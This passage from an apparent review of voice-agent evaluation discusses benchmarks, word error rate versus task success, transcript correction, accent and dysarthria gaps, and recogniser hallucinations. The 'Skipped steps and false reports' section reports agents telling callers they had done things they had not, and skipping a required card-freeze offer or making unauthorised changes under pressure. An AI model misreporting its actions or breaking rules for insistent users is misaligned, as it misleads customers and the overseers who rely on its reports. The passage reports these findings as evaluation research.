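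But a model can reason well about spoken questions and still fail at spoken tasks. Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered 97% of questions correctly on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken puzzles in logic, navigation and counting, but completed only 38% of τ-Voice calls. The puzzles involve no email addresses, tools or long conversations, any of which could explain the lower score on τ-Voice. Task difficulty matters too. OpenAI's original system completed 39% of τ-Voice calls, but it made the correct final tool calls in 85% of the conversations with human participants that Artificial Analysis scored, where the requests were simpler, such as booking a dental check-up.

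### Skipped steps and false reports

τ-Voice judges mainly the final state of the database, so an agent can break a rule on the way and still pass. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, looked at the route as well as the result. They work for Veris AI, a company that runs simulations for testing agents, and in July 2026 they put 11 voice agents through 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card service. Each agent faced the same 100 situations three times. A language model then judged each call from the conversation, the tool calls and the records that came back.

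The agents handled 63% of the calls correctly, and individual agents scored from 43% to 71%. Bad connections caused very few of the failures, since 98% of calls went through. Agents did worst on calls that needed several dependent steps, at 52%. They did best when callers tried to trick or pressure them, at 73%, because they were good at refusing openly improper requests. They were worse at withholding the reason for a refusal, and passed only 13 of the 33 calls in which a caller who had failed the identity check tried to find out which detail was wrong.

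The most striking failure involved the bank's rule that agents must offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before ordering a new one. Agents followed the rule in 13 of 33 calls when impatient callers tried to skip the offer, but in only one when callers flatly demanded a replacement without a freeze. These agents may well have heard every word, and the lapse resembles the unauthorised changes that Fan and colleagues saw agents make for insistent callers. A customer who gets the new card would have no reason to complain, even though a thief could still be using the old one.

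Meyer and colleagues also found agents whose actions did not match what they told callers. One agent said that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. A review found at least 27 such mismatches across 10 of the 11 agents. That is about 2% of the 1,290 criteria the agents failed, so false reports were much less common than skipped or wrong steps. The count depends on the written explanations of a single language-model judge, which Meyer and colleagues did not check against human judgements.

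As in τ-Voice, how often an agent interrupted callers had little to do with whether it succeeded. The agents built on the platforms Vapi and LiveKit used the same language model and synthesiser. The Vapi agent interrupted callers 54 times per 100 calls and completed 69% of calls, while the LiveKit agent interrupted seven times per 100 calls and completed 70%.

VAmoS Bench has no typed version of its calls, so it cannot show how many of these failures come from speech. Text agents make similar ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) tested text agents on 507 business tasks, such as insurance and IT support requests, and Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% on a single attempt. Many of the failed attempts looked like successes, with valid database changes and a normal end to the conversation.

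## Why can a nearly correct transcript still lose the user's intent?

A transcript can have almost every word right and still lead a voice agent to do the opposite of what the caller asked. Suppose a caller says "Do not leave the package with a neighbour" and the recogniser drops "not". Only one of the eight words is missing, but the agent may leave the package with a neighbour. Word error rate (WER) gives every word equal weight, even though a task usually depends on only a few of them.

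### Which words a tool call depends on

Wang and colleagues found that one-word edits did far more damage when they changed a number than when they changed a word like "the", and the most damage when they changed a negation. They also ran three real recognisers on 594 requests in synthetic speech and counted how often a wrong tool call followed each kind of recognition error.

| Word affected | Accuracy lost from one edited word (points) | Wrong calls after a real recognition error |
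|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Number | 21.9 | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Name | 17.1 | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Word that signals the type of request | 12.4 | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| Other detail the tool needs | 9.5 | 29 of 159 (18%) |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 19 of 201 (9%) |
| Anything else | 1.4 | 17 of 236 (7%) |

The right-hand column is harder to interpret because a transcript with several errors appears in several rows, and only one of those errors may have spoiled the call. The order is still the same. About four fifths of the errors in that column did no harm, and nearly half fell on words in the bottom two rows, where errors seldom mattered.

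WER is still somewhat useful for comparing recognisers. The language model made the right decision for 82.3% of requests from accurate transcripts. With transcripts from the three recognisers, which had WERs of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, that figure fell to 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% respectively. Ranking the recognisers by WER therefore gave the same order as ranking them by correct tool-call decisions.

WER is much worse at identifying which requests will fail. Wang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an edited request would produce a wrong call. They scored it by how often it rated a failing request as riskier than a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. With only the share of words changed and a few similar facts, the model scored 0.62. Adding the role of the changed word and some measures of meaning raised the score to 0.78. This comparison is a little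 unfair to WER because each edit changed a single word, so WER varied only with the length of the request.

Measuring how much errors change a transcript's meaning helps only modestly. Kim, Arora and colleagues at Facebook proposed such a measure in *Semantic Distance* (2021) because WER counts literal errors but doesn't measure how much they change the meaning. In Wang and colleagues' test, two measures of this kind raised the score only from 0.62 to 0.70. One likely reason is that most general measures treat "fifteen Oak Street" and "fifty Oak Street" as nearly the same in meaning, even though confusing them would send a delivery driver to the wrong address.

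### More wrong words, fewer misunderstandings

Researchers have known about this mismatch for decades. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) showed that a recogniser could get more words wrong and still help a system understand more requests. The work, done at Microsoft, used spoken questions about air travel, such as "Show me the flight from Seattle to Boston". The system had to identify the type of request and fill in its *slots*, such as the departure and arrival cities.

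Speech recognisers of that period combined the sound with a language model's estimate of which word sequences were likely. This was usually a trigram model, which predicted each word from the two before it. Wang, Acero and Chelba replaced the trigram model with one built from the requests the system had to understand, including rules for the forms a city name or a date can take. They tested both models on 469 sentences.

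| Error rate | Trigram model | Model built for understanding | Accurate transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8.2% | 12.0% | – |
| Type of request | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Slots | 11.6% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The new model made its extra mistakes mostly in the phrases around the slots. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma" into "a flight the flights from Memphis to Tacoma", which is ungrammatical but has both cities right. In another sentence, the trigram model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines" and lost the airline's name.

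The advantage was smaller with a more accurate recogniser, where word errors were 6.0% for the trigram model and 7.6% for the new one, and slot errors were almost equal at 9.0% and 8.8%. The new model still misidentified the type of request far less often, 3.8% of the time against 6.8%. But it was too slow to be practical at the time, and even the faster of the two set-ups took 180 times the length of the recording. Wang, Acero and Chelba noted that AT&T researchers had reported a milder version of the finding in 1998, but that many colleagues still assumed fewer wrong words meant better understanding.

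### Key entities in EVA-Bench

EVA-Bench, which Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow released in May 2026, applies the same idea to whole conversations. Its 213 scenarios cover an airline (50), staff services at a healthcare employer (83) and IT support (80). Callers must give confirmation codes, employee IDs, licence numbers and similar details. The researchers tested 12 systems (seven cascades, two hybrids and three speech-to-speech models) and ran each scenario five times.

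EVA-Bench grades every conversation pass or fail on accuracy and, separately, on experience. To pass on accuracy, the agent must complete the task, stay reasonably faithful to its instructions and the tool results, and say details such as codes correctly. To pass on experience, it must reply at the right time, keep the conversation moving and be brief enough for a listener to follow. Language models judge most of these qualities, while software checks task completion and timing directly.

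No system passed more than half of its conversations on accuracy and also more than half on experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, came closest, with 47% for accuracy and 57% for experience. It completed 74% of tasks but often broke a company rule in the process. A cascade of the Nova-3 recogniser, GPT-5.4 and the Sonic 3 synthesiser had the best accuracy score, 50%, but passed under 1% of conversations on experience because its replies were too slow. The cascade was also inconsistent. It passed 81% of scenarios on accuracy at least once in five attempts, but its estimated chance of passing all five averaged 22%.

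For cascades, Bogavelli and colleagues also measured the share of key entities that the recogniser transcribed correctly. A language model picks out the names, dates and codes in what the caller said and checks each one against the transcript. It accepts a different way of writing the same value, but counts a confirmation code with one wrong character as an error. ElevenLabs' Scribe got nearly all key entities right, while the other five recognisers got 59% to 78% right.

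### What a correlation of 0.93 can show

Across the seven cascades, key-entity accuracy and task completion rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Systems that transcribed fewer than 70% of key entities correctly completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others. *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* (2026), ServiceNow's article on an earlier, airline-only release, had already identified the transcription of names and codes as a dominant cause of failure.

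The correlation is based on only seven systems, so by the usual approximation the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.99. Two of the systems also share a recogniser, which leaves only six distinct recognisers.

The cascades also differed in their language models, which affect task completion. Scribe, the most accurate recogniser, was paired with the capable Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the three cascades with the lowest task completion used smaller or cheaper language models. The two cascades with Nova-3 transcribed key entities about equally well, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4 mini only 47%. Their synthesisers differed too, but that seems unlikely to explain a 14-point gap.

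Several cascades also stopped responding after short answers such as "Yes, that's correct", and in two of them more than a third of conversations failed to finish properly. If a recogniser or turn detector misses a short "yes", the task can fail even when every code was right.

The correlation also doesn't show that key-entity accuracy predicts success better than WER does, because a recogniser that is good at codes is usually good at other words too. Running every recogniser with the same language model would be a much better test of whether key-entity accuracy causes success.

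### The same agents with an accent and noise

Changing only the caller's audio comes closer to such a test because the agent stays the same. Bogavelli and colleagues reran 90 of the scenarios three times each with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. The table shows each cascade's task completion on all 213 clean scenarios, then the change in percentage points on the 90 rerun scenarios.

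| Recogniser and language model | Clean | Accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Parakeet, Gemma 4 31B | 64% | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 | 61% | −14 | −20 | −31 |
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | −12 | −19 | −31 |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5 27B | 42% | −13 | −20 | −23 |
| Ink-Whisper, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | −11 | 0 | −18 |
| Cohere Transcribe, Gemma 4 26B | 34% | −18 | −7 | −15 |

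On average, the cascades lost 10 points to the accent, 10 to noise and 18 to 19 to both. The two Nova-3 cascades lost almost the same amount in each condition, although one has a much stronger language model. This supports the idea that speech recognition limited their success better than the correlation does, and it suggests that a stronger language model did little to make up for bad audio. However, the two cascades also shared turn-detection software, which noise can disrupt too.

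The three speech-to-speech models lost at most 5 points on average in any condition. Noise lowered their experience scores more, mainly because their replies were badly timed. One of the hybrids, which also takes in audio directly, lost 15 points with the accented caller, so direct audio input does not by itself prevent large losses. The accent results come from one French-accented voice, which does not represent accents in general. The accented caller also had a different voice, so some of the effect may come from the voice rather than the accent.

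EVA-Bench found the same weakness for codes in the agents' own speech. The Sonic 3 synthesiser read the airport code LAX as "LEX". Another synthesiser, Kokoro, dropped the K from flight number SK915 in three consecutive turns. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the last digit off a ten-digit number, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live put the name "Pavel" in the middle of a visa petition number. In a cascade, the written reply can be correct even when the speech is wrong. If the caller later repeats the wrong code to another agent, even a flawless recogniser will pass on the wrong value.

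### Three identifiers in one call

Small error rates add up across the details of a task, just as they do across the letters of a spelled email address. Suppose an agent needs a name, a confirmation code and a date, and hears each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or 73% of calls. To get all three right in 95% of calls, the agent would need to hear each one correctly 98.3% of the time. WER hardly registers the problem. If a caller speaks 200 words and the recogniser gets one confirmation code wrong, counting the code as a word, the error rate is 0.5% and the task still fails.

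Real errors are not quite independent. When Ray and Barres had agents collect three details per call, the agents got 75% of the details right and all three right in 53% of calls. If the errors were independent, all three would be right in about 42% of calls. Mistakes probably cluster in calls with a difficult voice or a poor line, which leaves more of the other calls free of errors.

### Passing on more than one transcript

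A cascade passes text from one program to the next, so engineers can try to repair the text before the agent acts on it. One option is to pass on more of what the recogniser computed. A recogniser estimates a probability for each next piece of text, given the audio and the text so far, and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole transcript. It usually compares several transcripts and outputs only the highest-scoring one.

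In the parcel request, the recognizer might give "fifty" a probability of 0.50 and "fifteen" 0.46. The ordinary transcript shows only "fifty", not how close the two were. A *confidence score* would include the 0.50 with the word, so the agent could ask the caller to confirm the number. A *candidate list*, or N-best list, would also show that the alternative was "fifteen".

Candidate lists can improve transcripts. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) describes adding a language model's score to each candidate and choosing the one with the best total. This helped in 28 of the 39 settings tested, but the benefit depended on how much the candidates differed. For example, if the user said "fifteen" but every candidate contains "fifty", choosing a different candidate won't correct the error.

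In *RECOVER* (2026), GPT-4o used several candidate transcripts to correct names and other entities, reducing errors on these by up to 48.9%. On extremely noisy recordings, merging parts of different candidates raised the overall WER from 35.8% to at least 40% because it added extra words, while selecting a single candidate kept WER below 35.8%. But selection isn't always better. For West Frisian, a language with little training data, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) reports a WER of 14.7% when Qwen3 chose from five candidates and 13.8% when it was given three examples and wrote its own version.

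*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions on recordings from distant microphones, concludes that the value of using language models to clean up transcripts "remains debatable", particularly when the recogniser is already strong.

These experiments scored transcripts, not completed tasks, and a voice agent could use candidates in ways that a transcriber can't. A language model generally can't tell whether 15 or 50 Oak Street is more likely, but a customer's saved address might settle it. In the SpeechGym example, the agent that repeated a failed lookup with the wrong zip code could have tried the recogniser's next candidate instead. A company would need to limit such retries so that an agent can't get through an identity check by guessing.

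Confidence scores are easier to pass on, but they help only if the recogniser gives low scores to the words it gets wrong. A wrong digit with a score of 0.99 would be accepted without a check. The evidence from candidate lists doesn't show whether recognisers give wrong words low scores often enough to help a voice agent.

### Telling the recogniser which names to expect

*Contextual biasing* gives the recogniser a list of words that the caller may use, such as streets in the delivery area, and makes it more likely to write them. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) compared several ways of doing this and extended the Whisper recogniser in two ways. The first version selects the most relevant entry on the list at each step, or none if none is relevant. The second adds each entry to the recogniser's vocabulary as a single item, so it can write an unusual name in one step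 instead of assembling it from fragments.

The second version worked best when the list contained only the right words. On a large set of YouTube recordings, it cut errors on the listed words from 48.1% to 5.7%. Overall WER fell only from 5.8% to 4.9%, because rare words make up so little of what people say. Someone looking only at WER would miss how much better the recogniser had become at recognising rare names.

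Real lists also contain words the caller doesn't say. Adding 250 such distractors raised the error rate on the listed words in the YouTube recordings only to 6.7%. But when the list contained only 250 irrelevant entries, the error rate on rare words in recordings of company earnings calls rose from 18.7% to 29.0%, mostly because the recogniser inserted names from the list that nobody had said. With the other version, which can treat every entry as irrelevant, the rate rose to 22.0%.

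Huber and Waibel also put the lists into the written instructions of three speech-language models. The models did well with short lists but badly with long ones. On the YouTube recordings, 250 distractors raised Qwen3-Omni's error rate on the listed words from 5.1% to 27.0%. The models also did better with words near the start of the list. On other recordings, Qwen3-Omni recovered much of the loss when it first checked each entry against the audio and dropped those it didn't detect.

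A list that is too long can also increase errors on ordinary words. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 1,000 terms reduced errors on technical terms from 20.4% to 15.4% and slightly improved the overall WER. A list of 2,000 terms still reduced errors on technical terms, to 16.2%, but raised WER from 6.3% to 9.3%.

Plain background information may help a recogniser less than a list. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports that adding context to the recogniser's instructions made no detectable difference to WER on oral-history recordings. An unchanged WER doesn't rule out more accurate names, as the YouTube figures show. The paper also notes that Google's documentation for its biasing feature warns developers about false positives.

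For voice agents, biasing works well for names that a company knows in advance, such as products, medicines and streets. It does little for "fifteen" and "fifty", which are both common words that any recogniser already treats as likely. If biasing towards a list of customers' names turns an unlisted surname into a listed one, a lookup that would have failed may open the wrong person's account.

### Letting a language model correct the text

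A language model can also rewrite the transcript before the agent uses it. It might turn "forxa 10 mg tablet" into "forxiga 10 mg tablet" because Forxiga is a real diabetes medicine. This can help when a recogniser makes many mistakes. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) reports that such correction cut the best recogniser's WER by about 18% for people whose speech had changed after treatment.

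But a corrector that cannot hear the recording can also spoil text that was right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*. They split each change in WER into three parts:

improvement in WER = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

with each part as a share of the words actually spoken. Two correctors with the same WER can therefore behave very differently, if one changes almost nothing and the other repairs and damages many words.

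The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, using either the text alone or both the text and the audio. The table shows the share of error-free drafts that contained at least one error after correction.

| Recordings | Correcting from text alone | Correcting with the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on science | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
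| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

In one medical recording, the text-only corrector changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". WER did not reveal this behaviour on the audiobooks and medical dictation, where text-only correction lowered it slightly.

Whether correction helps depends on how many transcripts are already right. On the synthetic recordings, 79 of every 100 draft transcripts had no errors, and text-only correction introduced errors into about 25 of those. Gemini reduced the number of errors in about five of the remaining 21. A corrector like this would do more harm than good when applied to the output of an accurate recogniser.

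The figures probably exaggerate the harm to meaning, since they include spelling changes such as "post operative" to "postoperative". The instructions also differed between the two conditions, although the text-only corrector's were stricter and included leaving a fragment alone if unsure. The pattern varied between models, and having the audio did not always prevent damage. Voxtral, an open model, seldom changed anything and did not consistently do less damage with the audio. GPT Audio, correcting another recogniser's transcripts with the audio available, damaged 21% and 31% of the correct ones on two of the three sets.

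A cascade already has a language model that reads the transcript, so a separate corrector needs to offer something that model lacks, which could be access to the audio. The audio let Gemini recover "seizure" from a transcript that read "see you soon". Without it, the corrector can only make the text more plausible, which may hide a mistake that the agent would otherwise have caught. In another medical recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal medicine, and the recogniser wrote "oxyconosol". The text-only corrector changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. Both versions have one wrong word, so WER did not change. An agent looking up "oxyconosol" would probably find nothing and have to ask, but "oxycontin" is a real medicine, so the lookup would succeed.

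## What goes wrong with real speakers and deployed systems?

The simulated callers in τ-Voice and EVA-Bench read out lines that a language model has already written. Real callers work out what to say as they speak, so they pause, start again and change their minds halfway through. Many also have a dialect or speech impairment that the synthetic voices don't cover.

### Changing your mind halfway through a request

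*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on 100 recordings of human speech. The 12 speakers included people with Korean and Russian backgrounds, and nearly all used the built-in microphones of everyday devices. They hesitated naturally while acting out situations the researchers gave them. The requests involved travel, banking, apartment searches and online orders, and some required several tool calls. An agent passed only if it made exactly the expected calls with the right arguments.

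The table shows how many recordings each agent passed, and how often it made a tool call before the user had finished speaking.

| Agent | Passed, all recordings | Passed, self-corrections | Early tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 17% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 18% |
| Cascade (Whisper, GPT-4o) | 45% | 18% | – |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 42% |
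| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23% |

In one recording, the user asks about a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 made its first tool call more than two seconds before the user finished, and searched for flights to Rome. It may have recognized every word correctly but acted too soon. The cascade waited until the user had finished but also searched for Rome. According to Lin and colleagues, Whisper closed the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received it. GPT-Realtime was the only agent to get both the tool calls and the spoken reply right.

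Calling a tool early to search for flights saves time, and the agent can search again if the city changes. But an agent that searched for Rome and then for Milan would fail this test because of the extra call, so the pass rates may exaggerate the harm from early searches. An early booking is more serious, since the user may have to pay to undo it.

The self-correction scores also come from very few recordings. They match 10 passes out of 17 for GPT-Realtime and three out of 17 for the cascade, although Lin and colleagues count 21 scenarios with corrections. GPT-Realtime did about as well on these as on everything else, so corrections may not have caused it any particular difficulty. Recording each request both with and without the correction would have shown whether they did. Ivry and colleagues recommend similar matched pairs for testing the effect of noise.

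Gemini Live 3.1 also failed to reply aloud to 22 of the 100 recordings, though it had still made tool calls in 86% of those cases. A customer who hears nothing after placing an order may well place it again. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released newer voice models since this test.

Corrections seem to be much easier for a model that has the whole recording before it answers. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech-language models on 2,300 general-knowledge questions, first spoken fluently and then with nine kinds of disruption. In one kind, the speaker asks about Italy and then says "No, wait, I mean, what is the capital of France?" Kimi-Audio kept 99% of its usual accuracy on such questions and the standard version of Qwen3-Omni kept 98%, but the smallest models kept only about half. This supports the idea that the live agents struggled with corrections largely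 because of timing, although quiz questions are also easier than a chain of tool calls.

Other disruptions reduced accuracy more. Repetitions such as "ca-ca-capital" lowered even the larger models' accuracy by about a sixth. When unrelated talk came before the question, Kimi-Audio's accuracy did not fall, but all three versions of Qwen3-Omni kept less than 30% of theirs. A drop that large suggests that they lost track of the question rather than misheard a word in it.

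Liu and colleagues wanted to know how models cope with people who have Parkinson's disease or have had a stroke, but all the speech they used was synthetic. They also compare the models with a human score of 97%, which isn't directly comparable because it measures whether listeners could make out the meaning, not whether they answered the questions correctly.

### Speech after a stroke or with ALS

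*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of people who do have such conditions. It has 1,000 questions about Spanish audio from YouTube, most of them multiple-choice, and 158 concern speakers who have had a stroke or who have ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles.

| Who answered | Typical speech | ALS or post-stroke speech |
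|---|---|---|
| Trained human listener | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73% | 75% |
| Whisper with a small text model | 58% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51% | 36% |
| The same small text model, without audio | 41% | 46% |

Gemini lost 19 percentage points and Gemma lost 15 on ALS and post-stroke speech, and both scored lower than a text model given no audio. The other models in the table held steady or improved. But the text model also did better on this group, so these questions were probably easier to guess, and models with steady scores may still have had some trouble recognizing the speech.

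A model can answer wrongly even when it has heard correctly. In one recording, a 28-year-old woman with ALS gives the date of her diagnosis and the life expectancy that doctors usually quote. Models were asked whether she has outlived it. The most common wrong answer was that this cannot be known, which a model could give even if it heard both the date and the life expectancy correctly.

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) compared 25 recognisers and speech-language models on dysarthric speech, which a neurological condition has made unclear. The 11,218 recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system had a word error rate (WER) of 13.4%, and Whisper's was 14.4%. Errors rose sharply with the severity of the speaker's impairment.

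Telling a model about such a caller's condition may not help. Moure and colleagues gave ten of the models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's description of the speech. This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse. One appeared to improve greatly, but only because it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it until it received fuller instructions. When the researchers gave two of the models another speaker's diagnosis, the results were about the same as with the right one.

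Training helped far more. After Moure and colleagues trained an open model, Voxtral Small, on dysarthric speech, its WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who weren't in the training data. Much of the problem therefore seems to be a lack of suitable training recordings rather than unintelligible speech. But a lower WER may not be enough for a particular person. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) concludes that WER alone can't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disorder.

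### Dialects, accents and children's voices

In the best-known study of unequal error rates, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to Mojarad and Tang's *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the word error rate was roughly double for speakers of African American English. The gap was as large on identical phrases, so the main cause was how the systems handled pronunciation rather than the speakers' choice of words.

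Mojarad and Tang measured two features of the dialect in 10,036 recorded utterances from 223 speakers: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening the end of a word, so that "west" becomes "wes'". Leaving out the verb raised the sentence's error rate more than shortening a word did. Shortening mostly harmed recognition of the shortened word and had little effect on overall WER, but it may matter more to a voice agent, for example if the caller lives on West Street. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

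In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether the gap in word error rate (WER) between accents is closing as recognisers improve. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets and shrank reliably over time in only two of them. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

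New systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. On one dataset, WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, not to improve on Whisper's English, and buyers don't have to choose the newest release. The trend is therefore better evidence of what developers test than of how good the best available recogniser is. Only 12 of the developers' 61 published evaluations of these systems considered accents.

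*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found much lower error rates for accented English. Its benchmark, WildASR, starts from recordings of real people in four languages. On 1,000 English recordings with non-native accents, seven recognisers had WERs of 2% to 7%. Both this result and that of Metzger and colleagues can be true, because Metzger and colleagues looked at the worst accent in each set. Tay and colleagues pooled the accents, so the average could hide a high error rate for one group. With regional accents in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, while the other six systems ranged from 38% to 63%. The researchers attributed Qwen2-Audio's advantage to its Chinese training data.

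Every system transcribed children's speech poorly. English WERs for children ranged from 18% to 29%, compared with under 3% for speakers over 50. Tay and colleagues also had a synthesiser read the children's sentences in a childlike voice. Whisper's WER was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. The synthetic accents in τ-Voice and EVA-Bench may also make accented speech look easier to recognise than it is.

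### Words that nobody said

When a recording stops in the middle of a sentence, a recogniser may finish the sentence itself. Tay and colleagues cut 2,345 English recordings short and found that seven recognisers invented or seriously altered meaning in 6% to 12% of the transcripts. On complete recordings of fewer than six words, they did so in between a fifth and two fifths of transcripts. People who listened to samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of only 4.7%, so most of the speech was clear enough to understand.

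Both conditions are common in phone calls, because a turn detector can cut a caller off and callers often answer with one or two words. Tay and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that turns "no I can" into "no I can't".

Breaks in the sound cause similar problems. Short bursts of noise between pieces of speech raised the average WER from 20% to 88% for English conversation, but only from 4% to 7% for sentences read aloud. In an example from these recordings in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), the recogniser transcribed "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" as "other things about her that look like a". Clipping, which is distortion from recording too loudly, raised WER for English conversation to 31%, but that figure includes all errors, not just invented words.

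*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, made the problem of invented text widely known. Zolkepli (2026) summarises its findings in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. The researchers used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech for research on aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to find or understand words. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely implied authority. Inventions were more common with speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. The 1% rate comes from research recordings and may be quite different for medical notes or calls to a clinic.

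Whisper still sometimes writes words when no one is speaking. Zolkepli gave the large-v3 version 42 clips of room noise with no speech, and it wrote words for 26 (61.9%). It did the same for 97% of 600 music clips. Whisper's text generator works much like a language model, so when the audio gives it little information, it produces likely text such as "thank you for watching". Many products limit this with a detector that passes only speech to the model, and Whisper's own software has further safeguards. Zolkepli tested the model without these safeguards, but notes that some software that companies use to run Whisper omits several of them.

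Training a recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One existing version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it correctly transcribed just 41% of real spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it came from. To fix this, Zolkepli added training clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases correctly. It still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

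A voice agent needs to recognise short replies without inventing words during silence. If a caller goes quiet while looking for an order number and the recogniser outputs "okay", the agent could take that as consent to whatever it last proposed. If the recogniser drops a real "yes", the call can stall, as it did for several cascades in EVA-Bench.

### Orders at the drive-through

Fast-food chains now use voice agents on a large scale. Taco Bell has them at more than 890 drive-throughs, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). At the burger chain Checkers & Rally's, they take 1.1 million orders a month. Reports from these restaurants show that orders go wrong but rarely establish that the agent misheard.

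PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the number of orders in which employees had to step in fell by half between January and December 2026. The system may have become better at hearing, but it may also have become better at asking questions or handling the menu. The count also leaves out wrong orders that nobody noticed.

In 2024, McDonald's ended a trial with IBM that had put voice ordering in more than 100 US restaurants. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that customers' videos of botched orders had spread widely, but it doesn't trace any of the errors to a misheard word. A bystander's voice or a mistake in handling the menu could also produce a wrong order.

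The company is now testing another system, Archy, in English and Spanish, and says it is accurate more than 90% of the time. If that figure refers to items rather than whole orders, the share of orders that are completely right will be lower, because errors add up across an order as they do across the details of a phone call.

PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the US rollout of the wider system will start in 2027, and that the system will also weigh bags before they leave the window. Weighing could reveal that an employee forgot to pack a burger. But if the scale compares the bag with the order on file, it won't detect an order that the agent misheard, because the kitchen will have made the order as recorded.

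Sataua also reports that Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurants, phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The voice agent kept treating this as an order for two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He couldn't easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that they later fixed. If they were right, the agent may have heard "half" correctly but failed to turn it into the right order. The account is second-hand, but it suggests that mishearing is not a safe assumption when a spoken order goes wrong.

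### Why call records miss so many errors

A company that looks for misheard orders in its transcripts will miss many of them, because the transcripts contain the same mistakes. If the recogniser writes "fifty" when the caller says "fifteen", both the transcript and the tool call show 50, and the call looks correct. The company finds the error only if someone listens to the recording or complains. With speech-to-speech agents, the separate transcript may also contain mistakes that the agent did not make.

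Many companies can't listen to every call, so they may ask a language model to review them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 242 retail and telecom test conversations. The human reviewers took about half an hour per case and could compare each spoken conversation with a typed version and a record of how it should have gone.

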